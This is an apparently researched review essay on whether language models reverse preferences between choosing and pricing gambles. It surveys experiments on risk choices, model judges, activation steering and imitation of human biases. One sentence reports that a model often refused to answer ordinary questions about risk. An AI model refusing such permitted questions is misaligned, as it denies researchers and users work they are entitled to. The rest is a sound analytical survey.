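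The dominance checks tested whether the models could compare gambles. The models were rarely inconsistent on these checks, but were inconsistent more often on the reversal pairs in all three formats. The experimenter concludes that the disagreement comes from pairs in which one bet has better odds and the other has a bigger prize, rather than from a general failure to compare gambles.

That is reasonable, but passing the dominance checks doesn't show that the models had reliable preferences between the other pairs. A dominance check requires no tradeoff, so even a model with no settled way of weighing odds against prizes can pass it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk. The models rejected options that were worse in both respects. Yet moving an option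 within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two.

Buchanan and Foster found that this instability affected which option a model chose only when the model was nearly indifferent. The two bets in a reversal pair are meant to be almost equally attractive, so such effects would show up in these choices.

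The LessWrong experimenter listed each bet first equally often so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't favor either bet. The habit could still produce reversals. A model that always picked the first option would have a choice share of .5 and an inconsistency rate of 50%, regardless of its prices. If it usually priced the $-bet higher, most of those reversals would be standard ones. Comparing the choices made in each order would show whether any of the four models behaved this way.

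### What happens when the prices are equal

The preprint counts two prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, so that a model's rounding to the nearest quarter isn't mistaken for a preference. This is sensible, but ties create a problem for both measures.

If a model prices each bet in the invented pair from earlier at its expected value, $6.30 and $6.25, the prices are only five cents apart, so every comparison counts as a tie and *q* is .5. The inconsistency rate is then *p* × .5 + (1 − *p*) × .5, which is .5 for any *p*, so a model that gives the two bets the same value can't score better than 50%.

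If this model always takes the safer bet when two bets are worth the same, its choice share is 1, so it scores 50% for standard reversals, zero for opposite ones, and 50% for minimum disagreement. But it hasn't contradicted itself, because someone who thinks two bets are equally good can take the safer one every time.

There is some evidence that language models choose the safer option when expected values are equal. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a large set of choices between a gamble and a sure option. Gemini 3 Flash took the gamble 97% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, 6% when it had the lower one, and 26% when the two were equal. At equal expected values, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also usually declined the gamble, taking it 28% and 32% of the time, while the older GPT-4o mini took it 57% of the time. The pairs of bets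 used to test for preference reversals don't include a sure option, so the preference for safety might be weaker there.

The averages don't show how often ties occurred, so ties may explain little of the four-model result or a good deal of it. They matter most for pairs with nearly equal expected values, and for models that calculate expected value when asked for a price. In the human experiments, Braga's comparisons leave ties out. Leaving them out here would require no new model calls and would show how often a model put a higher price on the bet it had rejected.

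### What the comparison with people lacks

No people answered questions about these 28 pairs of bets. Since human reversal rates depend on the bets, we can't tell from the models' figures whether models reverse more or less often than people do. A comparison would require asking people the same questions about the same bets.

The models also had no real stakes, so the fairest comparison is with the human experiments that used imaginary bets.

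The separate sessions are a bigger difference. The result applies directly to a company that sends each question to a model separately, but less so to someone who asks for a recommendation and a price in the same conversation. The experimenter suggests repeating the study with all the questions in one session and varying whether the choice or the prices come first.

The way an experimenter groups the questions can change a model's choices even before any prices are involved, so the results of a preference reversal study could depend on the grouping. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, when the options had equal expected value, the small OpenAI model GPT-5 nano took the gamble 14% of the time in the condition labeled "single", 20% in "memory" and 44% in "joint". Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, varied less, at 38%, 47% and 39%, and gambled most often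 in "memory".

### Studies of prices alone

The human reversal comes mostly from overpriced $-bets, so it matters whether models overprice long shots. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, for the most they would pay to play various lotteries. They ran each model 100 times and took the median answer. The instructions said that no calculation was needed, but most of the answers match expected value:

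| Lottery | Expected value | The seven models' median prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | all $10 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | all $90 |
| 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $59 to $60 |
| 60% chance of $400 | $240 | six at $240, one at $160 |
| 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | six at $6,000, one at $5,750 |

None of the models overpriced the 10% chance. These were buying prices, though, and people overprice $-bets much less when buying than when selling. Erdem and Ashok also asked all their questions in sequence within each session, and never had the models choose between two of these lotteries. Their results are some evidence that models don't generally overprice long shots, but they don't contradict the LessWrong experiment.

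A standard reversal can also happen without an inflated price. Suppose the $-bet in the invented pair offered $27 instead of $25. Its expected value would be $6.75, compared with $6.30 for the P-bet. A model that priced both bets at expected value but chose cautiously would price the $-bet 45 cents higher and still take the P-bet. That gap is too large to count as a tie, so the price and the choice would really disagree. To detect this, one could compare pairs in which the $-bet has the higher expected value with pairs in which the P-bet does. If this were the whole explanation, standard reversals would occur only in the first group.

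Other studies of pricing are further from the reversal experiments. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, which has no second bet to choose or price. In its usual version, a coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected payoff is infinite, but people typically offer only a small amount to play. Huang and colleagues warn that a model can give a cautious-looking answer without reaching it the way a person would. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that stated prices can also conflict with one another, though they tested items other than gambles.

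### Would newer models do the same?

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices of several models released since the experiment. The researchers offered each model either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here an invented currency) or a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and made each offer 50 times. They then estimated the sure amount at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure option, which gives a certainty equivalent without asking for a price.

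OpenAI's full-size models moved toward expected value over time. The estimated certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, compared with an expected value of 10. Because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues treat a figure of about 9.5 as risk neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same certainty equivalent each time, and changing the order of the options made no difference.

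Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate expected value. A model that did this for both choices and prices should not reverse, except when the two bets had the same expected value. A switching point between 9 and 10 means that the model broke a tie cautiously, taking the sure 10 tokens over a gamble with an expected value of 10. Such a model could still get a high inconsistency rate on close pairs under the tie rule described above.

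But steady, risk-neutral choices in this test don't guarantee consistent answers about reversal pairs. All the gambles had even odds, so none resembled a $-bet. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a certainty equivalent of about 9.6 tokens when playing for itself, yet it was also one of the four models whose choices conflicted with their prices in the LessWrong experiment, though the two studies may have used different versions.

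Several newer models also became more cautious with larger amounts of money. The certainty equivalents of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about 5% below expected value for gambles with an expected value of $10, and roughly 15% below at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from matching expected value to about 8% below it. A replication that used only small prizes, as the LessWrong experiment did, could miss reversals that appear with larger ones.

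Claude Opus 5 was less steady than the other new models. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven sure amounts together or separately. In the LessWrong experiment, the models saw both bets when choosing but priced them one at a time, so a model this sensitive to presentation would be a good one to test for reversals.

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to change parts of it. Mikaelson and colleagues note that users can't turn off reasoning in several of the newest models, so the lowest setting on those models might involve more reasoning than it did on older ones. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer questions about risk, whereas the four models in the LessWrong experiment never refused outright.

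## Do models' prices, ratings and choices disagree outside simple gambles?

Models' prices, ratings and choices often disagree outside gambles too, but no study seems to show that they disagree in the same direction as people's. People's preferences can reverse even when no risk is involved. For example, students chose the earlier of two payments but put a higher cash value on the later, larger one. To find the same reversal in a model, an experimenter would have to ask it to choose between two options and to price each one, then check whether the amount of money affected the prices more than the choices. The four-model gamble experiment did this. The studies of flights, hotel rooms, moral values and written answers each leave out part of that design, so they can show only that a model's answers depend on the format of the question.

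### Pricing one item and comparing two

In August 2026, Ford and colleagues published the most thorough of these studies. They gave six models a short description of a user, such as a traveler whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question on the user's behalf:

- **Item question:** What is the most this user would pay for this flight? (The question gives no price.)
- **Pair question:** Here are two flights with their prices. How much should we add to the price of Flight B to make the user indifferent between them? (A negative answer means that B would have to become cheaper.)

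They did the same for apartments and hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each. Every model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, in stateless calls.

If a model has a single dollar value for each item, that value determines both answers. An offer is worth the item's value minus its price, so the answer to the pair question should be:

(value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

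Suppose Flight A takes eight hours and costs $300, and Flight B takes six hours and costs $380. When asked about each flight separately, a model answers on average that the user would pay up to $340 for A and $450 for B. The user would then come out $40 ahead with A and $70 ahead with B, so when asked to compare the two, the model should answer that B is the better offer by $30.

Now suppose its average answer to the pair question is $90. The two formats differ by $60, or about 18% of the average price of the two flights, but Flight B comes out ahead in both. If the answer had been −$10, the difference would have been only $40, but Flight A would have come out ahead in the pair question. A reversal occurs only when the two answers fall on opposite sides of zero, so even a large difference may not produce one.

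Ford and colleagues made 48 of these comparisons for each model. They counted a disagreement as reliable if random variation in the answers couldn't easily explain it. They counted a reversal only if the model reliably favored a different offer in each format.

| Model | Reliable disagreements (of 48) | Reversals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) |
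| GPT-5.5 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) |

The size of a disagreement had little to do with whether it produced a reversal. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons across the six models, the formats reliably disagreed by at least a quarter of the average price, but only one comparison was a reversal. Only 6 of the 108 flight comparisons had disagreements that large, yet 12 of the 108 were reversals. A likely reason is that the hotel offers were so far apart, from $100 to $1,000 a night and from half a star to five stars. When one offer is hundreds of dollars better than another, an error of $150 doesn't change which one is valued more.

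The reversal rates aren't comparable with those from the gamble experiment. Ford and colleagues left out any comparison in which the result in either format was close to neutral, whereas the gamble experiment used bets chosen to be close in value and counted every conflicting pair of answers.

They also tested all the answers together. For each model, domain and user description, they searched for the set of dollar values, one per item, that came closest to reproducing the model's average answers. The values could be anything, so the test didn't assume that the model cared about any particular feature of a flight or a room. They checked whether the remaining errors were too large to be explained by random variation in the model's answers. For five of the models, the errors were too large in all nine combinations of domain and user description, and for Qwen they were too large in four.

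Qwen had a better record even though its typical error was the largest of the six models for both flights ($18) and hotels ($247). For one apartment user, an error of $67 wasn't statistically significant for Qwen, while an error of $35 was for GPT-5.5. Qwen's answers apparently varied so much from one call to the next that chance could account for more of the error.

Typical errors were between 2% and 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel errors were larger partly because that test had to fit 23 average answers with only three values, one for each type of room, while a flight test had 19 values for 38 answers. Some of the error arises within the pair questions alone, because comparing A with B directly sometimes gave a different result from comparing each with a third offer.

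The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she spends, which rules out a fixed budget. A traveler with $200 to spend might pay at most $200 for either of two good hotels and still clearly prefer one of them. A model that described her preferences accurately would fail the test. Several user descriptions stress low prices, and one mentions "a reasonable rental budget," so fixed budgets could explain some of the disagreement. They seem less likely to explain errors this large in so many combinations.

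Both questions in this study ask for a dollar amount, so it doesn't test bids against choices. The sign of an answer to the pair question implies a preference, but the model never picks an offer directly. The pair question is closer to the task in which students filled in a missing prize to make two bets equally attractive. If answering in dollars gives extra weight to money, it should do so in both formats, so scale compatibility makes no clear prediction about how the two will differ. Ford and colleagues report how large the disagreements were, but not whether one format tended to favor the more expensive offer. Asking the models to pick an offer from each of the same pairs would make the study a test of bids against choices.

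### Prices inferred from hotel choices

Researchers can also infer a price from a model's choices without asking for one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* gave three models 240 pairs of rooms at a Hong Kong hotel and had them choose one room from each pair for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and four extras, such as access to the hotel's club.

The researchers then fitted a formula to the choices. Each amenity adds points to a room's score, each extra dollar takes points away, and the model is more likely to choose the room with the higher score. If a harbor view adds as many points as a discount of HK$300, the implied willingness to pay for the view is HK$300. Some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, were:

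| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (2015 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Club access** | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| **Refundable booking** | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| **Harbor view** | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

The models' choices generally implied higher values than people's choices did. For all three models, the implied values of club access and refundable booking were much higher than the human values. The exceptions were the harbor view and a higher floor, which had lower implied values for all three models than for people.

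These values depended heavily on the wording. Cutting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the original description of the club roughly halved the value of club access in all three models. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets doubled the value of the harbor view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Part of this is reasonable, since a club with breakfast is better than one that might not serve any. Swapping the order of the two rooms is a cleaner test, because it adds no information. The swap raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and cut Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, Gemini's values changed little, but Llama's varied widely and some became negative.

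Describing the user had even larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. That figure shouldn't be read as a bid, because the method divides the weight of an amenity by the weight of price, which gives very large values when price hardly affects the choice. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate any values.

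*PriceBench* (2026), a newer study of models that book hotels, found that the amounts were similarly sensitive but the preferences behind them were more stable. Changing the question's format changed how sharply a model chose and the dollar values inferred from its choices. It didn't change which way any model leaned between price and quality, at least where the researchers could estimate both. Higher prices made a room less attractive in every case but one, a small model whose price effect was indistinguishable from zero.

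Neither study compares these inferred prices with prices that the models state directly. Such a comparison would need identical descriptions for both, because changing a single clause can double the inferred price, and that effect could be mistaken for a difference between choosing and pricing.

### Letting a model answer "it depends"

A forced choice records a weak preference the same way as a strong one, which can make a model look more inconsistent than it is. This has been a problem in research on whether models act on their stated values. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle and then had them choose in particular situations. In one example, they asked whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, then had the model play a man choosing between a richer woman and a more attractive one. The share of answers that followed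 a principle differed between the general questions and the particular situations by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

However, the general and particular questions aren't equivalent. Most people could care more about looks, and Peter could still choose the richer woman. These gaps show that context affects the models' answers, but they don't violate procedure invariance.

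*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) examined how much of the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences comes from forcing them to choose one option. Twenty-four models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, which gave a stated ranking. They also chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave a revealed ranking. In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends."

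| Where the model could give a neutral answer | How well the stated and revealed rankings matched |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models |
| Only in the abstract comparisons | Much better: for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7 |
| In both tasks | Badly: for many models, the correlation was near zero or negative |

Much of this pattern arises because the researchers left out neutral answers when they calculated the rankings. For the stated ranking, this removed comparisons in which the model had no firm preference, so the remaining ones predicted its choices better. But some models gave neutral answers to nearly all of the dilemmas, which left little data for their revealed rankings. If a model answers "depends" 95% of the time, its revealed ranking rests on 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas, so a low correlation in that condition is weak evidence that its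 choices contradict its stated values.

A neutral option could also help identify ties between gambles. If a model usually picks the P-bet but answers "equally good" when that option is offered, its original choice only broke a tie. If it still picks the P-bet, a higher price for the $-bet is a more serious contradiction.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring a model's choices closer to its stated ranking by including that ranking in the prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and it made the Claude models' choices match their rankings less closely.

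### Scores and verdicts from model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge can score each answer separately, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Scoring resembles pricing in that the judge evaluates one option at a time and gives a number. But in people, the reversal seems to depend on answering in money, since students' ratings of delayed payments agreed with their choices. A conflict between a judge's scores and its choices therefore isn't evidence of the reversal found in people.

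Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made an early comparison of the two formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo and human annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, and also compared pairs of answers to the same instruction. The researchers reported that the formats disagreed about 60% of the time, which sounds worse than it is:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
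| One format was a tie and the other had a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| The formats had opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format, as expected when the scale has only seven points and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly used two of them. Strict reversals, where the two formats have opposite winners, made up 9% of the model's comparisons and 14% of the people's. The model's figure is low partly because its answers rarely produced a winner in both formats. Among comparisons with a winner in both, the winners were opposite 38% of the time for the model and 34% for people. Random answers would give 50%, so the two formats agreed only moderately well even without the ties.

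Bansal and colleagues suggest that people rate dense answers higher but favor accuracy when they compare answers. This would resemble the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choices. But in one example they discuss, the people comparing the answers preferred the denser one, while the people rating them marked it down, so the disagreement has no clear direction here either.

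Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which system looked better. The researchers built two systems, one trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Each generated 64 answers and kept the most promising one. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11 percentage points and the ratings-trained system by 5. When people rated answers, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer's choice of which training data to buy could therefore depend on which test they used.

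If ties cause most of the conflict, finer scores should reduce it. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this by averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of giving each of two answers a 4, and otherwise gives the first a 5 and the second a 3. Both most often score 4, but their averages are 4.3 and 3.7. Averages like these on a 100-point scale, together with a new way of settling close comparisons, cut Llama 3.1 70B's conflict rate from 23.3% to 14.9%. The paper counts a tie in one format as a conflict, so these figures don't show how many strict reversals remained.

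Models can still give tied scores on a longer scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100. In more than half of 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score even though the study's reference standard favored one of them. When the researchers showed it the tied pairs side by side and allowed it to call them equal, it picked a winner 98% of the time and agreed with the reference standard in 79% of cases. So the comparisons picked up differences between answers that the scores missed.

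*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about comparisons. Its two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, gave competing answers average scores that differed by less than half a point out of ten. When comparing the answers directly, the judges still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. Both models are smaller and older than GPT-5, and when two answers are equally good, there is no correct winner. Whether a comparison adds information or noise probably depends on both the judge and how different the answers are.

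Two studies from October 2026 suggest that scores and comparisons mostly rank answers in the same order. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs in which one answer used a user's history appropriately and the other contained a known error. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of cases and tied in 35.9%, so the wrong answer scored higher in about 1%. In direct comparisons, the judges chose the right answer 89.0% of the time. The two formats therefore gave opposite winners in at most about 12% of cases, and probably fewer. However, these pairs were easier to judge than a reversal pair because one answer really was better.

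*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) used models to review academic papers. Comparing papers initially seemed to work better than rating them, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for where on the scale each method placed its scores. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons had. In the gamble experiment, recalibrating the prices this way wouldn't remove the reversal, because raising or lowering every price together leaves the $-bet priced above the P-bet.

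## What could produce the pattern in a language model?

No study seems to have tested why the four models in the LessWrong experiment chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher, so the evidence comes from research on how models handle risk in other tasks.

The pattern matches the human one, but that doesn't show that it has a human cause. Consider a 90% chance of $7 against a 25% chance of $27. A model could choose the first bet and put a higher price on the second for several reasons:

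- It gives money more weight when the answer is an amount of money, as scale compatibility says people do.
- It works out the expected values when asked for a price, which puts the $-bet slightly ahead without overpricing it. When asked to choose, it skips the arithmetic and picks the bet that looks safer.
- It imitates the way people answer such questions in its training text.
- It recognizes a famous experiment and repeats the published result.

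Some of these causes can work together. For example, a model could have learned from human writing to give money more weight in prices.

### More weight on money in prices

The contingent weighting formula applies to a language model as easily as to a person. With the exponents from the earlier example (.7 for choosing and .9 for pricing), a bet's price would exceed the value implied by choices by 3% if the chance of winning were 90%, by 25% at 50%, by 55% at 25%, and by more than 100% at 10%.

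A good fit to this formula wouldn't prove much, though. With a pricing exponent of 1, the formula gives exactly the expected value, so it also fits a model that prices by calculating expected value and chooses cautiously.

It would help distinguish the two explanations to ask what chance of winning $40 would be as good as each bet. A model that calculates would answer about 16% for the P-bet and 17% for the $-bet, so it would still rate the $-bet higher. If the extra weight on money depends on answering in dollars, it should disappear here, and with an exponent of .7 the answers would be about 27% for the P-bet and 19% for the $-bet.

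### Evidence from inside a model

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared choices and prices in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. All their gambles had possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100, with varying probabilities. They measured the model's preferences in two ways:

1. **Choices.** The model chose between two random gambles. The winner stayed, a new random gamble replaced the loser, and the model chose again with no record of its earlier choices. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles it favored tended to stay longer, which showed how strongly it favored each kind.
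2. **Prices.** The model stated the most it would pay to play each gamble if it started with $100. Zhu and colleagues call this a certainty equivalent, though strictly it is a buying price.

The choices produced a more finely graded pattern of preferences than the prices did. But two patterns can differ in shape and still rank the gambles the same way. If three gambles have prices of $20, $40 and $60 and choice scores of 1, 3 and 9, both measures rank them in the same order. Zhu and colleagues compare the overall patterns but don't count the pairs of gambles that the two measures rank in opposite orders, so their results don't show how often the model's preferences reversed.

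They then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. From these, they calculated one set of weights that predicted the choice scores and another that predicted the prices. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations, a technique known as steering, can change the model's answers.

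Steering with either direction changed the model's later choices, such as between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Pushing one way made it take more risks, and pushing the other way made it take fewer. By comparison, a direction based on the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect.

The most relevant result here is that the price direction also affected choices. If prices and choices depended on unrelated quantities inside the model, a direction that predicts prices should have no particular effect on choices. The price and choice directions also became more alike in the later layers, with their correlation rising from −.63 in layer 1 to .64 in layer 41. Both results suggest that choices and prices depend partly on a shared variable, perhaps an estimate of how good a gamble is.

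However, the two directions could be similar for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues calculated both from the same activations, which may have made them more alike. The shared variable could also be expected value, because a gamble with a higher expected value should do well on both measures. In that case, we would learn little from the similarity about how the model weighs a high chance of winning against a large prize.

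The experiment also tested how steering affects choices, but not how it affects prices. A useful next step would be to steer the model both when it chooses between the bets in reversal pairs and when it prices them. If the variable controls both answers, the choice share and the pricing share should move together. Even then, the model could weight the bets' attributes differently in the two tasks, as in contingent weighting.

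Steering can also change a model's behavior without showing what normally causes that behavior. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a similar technique to change how models divided money in simple games, and found that rewording the games changed the models' choices too. The Gemma result may not apply to other models. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller version of Gemma, but the smaller model always took the risky option and steering hardly changed its choices.

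### Calculating prices but not choices

Pricing a bet requires a number, which may prompt a model to do arithmetic, while choosing between two bets requires only a one-letter answer. If this difference causes the reversals, they should occur mainly when the $-bet has the higher expected value, and they should largely disappear if the model calculates in both tasks.

Some models do seem to calculate more than others. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups, which the researchers call reasoning models and conversational models:

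| | Correlation with always choosing the higher expected value | Effect of changing the order or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | .86 to 1 | Small |
| Leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below .5 | Large |

Neither group behaved much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but its choices correlated only .42 with the human ones. People's choices correlated .14 with expected value, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

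Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Versions of two other open models showed a similar split.

This supports part of the calculation hypothesis, but it doesn't show that any model calculates more for prices than for choices, because Ge and colleagues tested only choices. The LessWrong experiment tests the hypothesis more directly, since it varied the amount of reasoning within each model. More reasoning reduced the reversals, as the hypothesis predicts, but didn't eliminate them. Andrews cites related work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in models' preferences, but fewer when the models used additional reasoning.

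Recent models often seem to follow expected value when they choose, too, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5 nano took a gamble over a sure amount 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 0.2% of the time when it had the lower one. Grok 4.3 did so 97% and 9% of the time. Both models leaned toward the sure option when the expected values were equal. If the four LessWrong models choose this way, calculated prices would explain reversals only when the two bets are very close in expected value. But comparing a gamble with a sure amount is easier than comparing two gambles, so the models may calculate less often when choosing between the bets in a reversal pair.

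Telling the model to calculate in both tasks would test this, but such instructions don't always work. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often brought them less close than that.

Another approach is to make the arithmetic harder. In some questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models then moved much further from expected value, while the leading reasoning models changed less. An experimenter could use such lists to describe reversal pairs in both the pricing and choice tasks. If calculated prices cause the reversals, removing the stated probabilities should affect the prices more than the choices.

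### Imitating people

Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so they may have picked up people's habits with bets. If so, their preferences should reverse more often in the situations where people's do. Comparing selling prices with buying prices is a good test. Imitation predicts a weaker asymmetry with buying prices than with selling prices, as in people, whereas calculation and scale compatibility predict little difference, since both kinds of price are in dollars.

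Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human preferences. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they were equal in value. In one version, they also told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave three similar examples. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances. Because the currencies were worth the same, the lottery amounted to a guaranteed 10 units.

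Both models were more likely to take the sure amount when it was in the currency that people preferred. When the sure amount was 10 units, equal to the lottery's value, copying people did not lower the expected payoff, and 37.5% of runs took the sure amount only if it was in the preferred currency. When it was 5 units, half the lottery's value, 17% still did. The two bets in a reversal pair are usually close in expected value, so copying people would lower the expected payoff only slightly.

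In a second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the examples so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't show which currency people like, because 12 units are worth more than 11. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's explanations always included the inference that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

A third study described an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses. Each toss could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The researchers told the models either that people disliked losses or that they readily took risks, and that the experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. They then estimated how heavily each model weighted losses compared with gains, where 1 means equally:

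| What the prompt said about people | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked losses, 10,583 participants | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Disliked losses, 43 participants | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Took risks readily, 10,583 participants | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Took risks readily, 43 participants | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The models followed the small experiment about as closely as the large one, although a sample of 43 is much less reliable.

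In the last study, which used real research papers, GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.79 after seeing the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about a bias can produce the same bias in a model. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may just have been following instructions. The currency studies are better evidence of imitation, because they asked for the models' own preferences.

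All four studies changed what the prompt said about people, not what the models had learned in training, and none had the models state prices. They show that these two models copy people's reported behavior even when it is irrelevant, but they don't show that the LessWrong reversals came from training text.

### Did models become more human-like?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of six such questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the more advanced models instead gave more rational answers. The six preference questions covered topics such as loss aversion and impatience, but not reversals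 between choices and prices.

The twelve models in this study came out between 2022 and 2024, and the newest were from the GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 generation. Later models have moved away from the human pattern on some risk questions. The reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested were mostly less human-like than the conversational ones, and OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward expected value since GPT-4.1. Bini and colleagues' results therefore don't imply that newer models will reverse more often.

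Bini and colleagues suggest that models became more human-like partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, but they didn't test this. Ge and colleagues examined open models at several stages of training and found no systematic effect from the stage that taught them which of two answers was better. They suspect that the reasoning and conversational versions diverged earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Running the reversal test at each stage would show when the pattern first appears.

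Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models more rational. They summarized prospect theory, an account of how people depart from expected utility, and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the models may have been imitating the human behavior described in the summary. Giving the models an equally long text on an unrelated subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

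### Recognizing a famous experiment

Models may have learned about preference reversals from papers and textbooks. A model that recognizes the experiment could repeat the published result even if it has no general tendency to overprice long shots. Or it could answer consistently, because textbooks usually present the reversal as a mistake.

Bini and colleagues took many of their questions from classic papers, so their models could well have seen them before. One question has two parts:

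- You have received $1,000. Do you want another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000?
- You have received $2,000. Do you want to lose $500 for certain, or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000?

The final amounts are the same in both parts, but most people choose the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second. GPT-4 gave this human answer every time, but Llama 3 70B never did. On another well-known question, about loss aversion, GPT-4 gave the rational answer every time. So even if the models recognized these questions, we can't predict their answers from that alone.

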